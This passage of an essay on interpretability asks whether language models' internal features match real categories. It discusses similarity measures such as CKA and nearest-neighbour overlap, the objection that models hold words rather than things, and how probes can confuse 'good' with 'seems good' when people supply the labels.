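*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal representations of language models using CKA, a measure of similarity. Models with random weights had an average score of 0.864, and trained models had 0.612. A raw score of 0.6 is therefore no evidence that two models have learned the same categories.

The surviving agreement about neighbors is also coarser than it looks. Its usual measure takes each item's k nearest neighbors in both models and counts the overlap:

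score = average over items of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original comparison of an image model with a language model. With 1,024 pictures and captions and k = 10, the score was 0.135, meaning the two models shared about 1.4 of every ten neighbors, compared with 0.1 by chance. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles to be near, so they will be its neighbors in both models. In a large one, its neighbors in the image model can be cars in the same pose, while its caption's neighbors in the language model can be captions about the same make. Two image models kept agreeing as the collection grew, so the measure itself didn't cause the drop. When the researchers set k to 1 percent of the items, so that it grew with the collection, the agreement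 between text and images also held steady.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organize the members within each category differently. Shani and colleagues found much the same when comparing models with people. For "bird", these findings are weak evidence that a model gets the category's boundary right, but they give reason to doubt that it gets finer distinctions right.

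Even if different models fully agreed on a category, it might not match the real one, because models trained on much the same text will share its mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures.

### Traces of the thing in text

A more radical objection is that the real category isn't in the network at all. A man is a king because of his place in a society, for instance between farmers and the bandits who threaten them, so it would make no sense to look for his kingship in the molecules of his body. Texts that mention kings are scattered traces of that social arrangement, and training leaves traces of those texts in the network. There is no reason for these to be in one place, so on this view studying weights and activations will reveal little about the category, and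 the features that researchers do find are features of words.

The first of the argument's two claims is that the model has the symbol and not the thing. A model may represent the word "king" and the way people talk about farmers and bandits without representing what kings do to a kingdom. Texts about birds differ from birds in the same way, so this is a fair warning about any feature that has been checked only against text. But what people write about birds depends partly on what birds are like, so the texts carry information about the animals. Researchers can test how much of this information a model has captured. A model that had only the symbol should fail on descriptions that avoid the usual words, and on facts that texts seldom state, such as how many legs a sparrow has.

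The second claim, that the traces stay scattered, is weaker. It may well be true of the weights, but in the activations, reuse favors combining the traces. If a model has to predict eggs, nests, feathers and migration, it helps to work out once that the animal is a bird and use the result for all four predictions. Otherwise, training has to build four separate, incomplete copies of the same inference, each from fewer examples. Researchers can also study a category even if it isn't confined to one neuron.

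The earlier swaps in Claude partly support this reply, since some uses of a category shared one vector but at least one did not. The model used the same vector for a country to answer several different questions about it, but the vector for "Spanish" did not control the language in which the model continued a passage.

### Lookalike categories

A model may also have two categories that agree on nearly every case anyone has tested. The example that worries people most is "good" and "seems good". Most actions that seem good to a careful judge are good, so a direction for either category will fit ordinary data. The theory of natural latents doesn't help tell them apart, because "seems good but is bad" is also a regular enough pattern in the world to count as natural.

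If the model's category and the real-world one differ in one case in a thousand, a set of 2,000 labelled examples will contain about two cases where they differ, and with probability 0.14 it will contain none. A probe for the wrong category would be about 99.9 percent accurate. For "bird", the solution is to test exceptions deliberately, which is the reason for holding out penguins and bats.

A further problem with "good" is that the labels come from people. When an action seems good to the labeller but isn't, the labeller marks it as good. "Seems good" then fits every label, even for the rare actions that should have distinguished it from "good", while "good" appears to be wrong about those actions. More labels of the same kind will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

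Whether a classifier learns "good" or "seems good" may depend on how strongly the model represents each. In a simple linear classifier, the update to a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. If "good" is three times as strong as "seems good", its weight initially grows three times as fast, and its contribution to the output grows nine times as fast. A classifier trained on imperfect labels could then still learn "good" if training stopped early enough. But we can't assume in advance that "good" is stronger, and if "seems good" is, the same effect would favor it.

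A safer approach is to collect cases where independent evidence later showed the truth, such as medical treatments that convinced doctors and then failed in trials. The researcher can describe each case as it looked at the time and check whether the model's variable matches the truth or what people then believed. The model may have read about the trials, so the researcher should use cases it could not have seen. Such cases are fairly easy to find for "diamond", because a laboratory can test the stone, but harder to find for "good", because people disagree about what the test would be.
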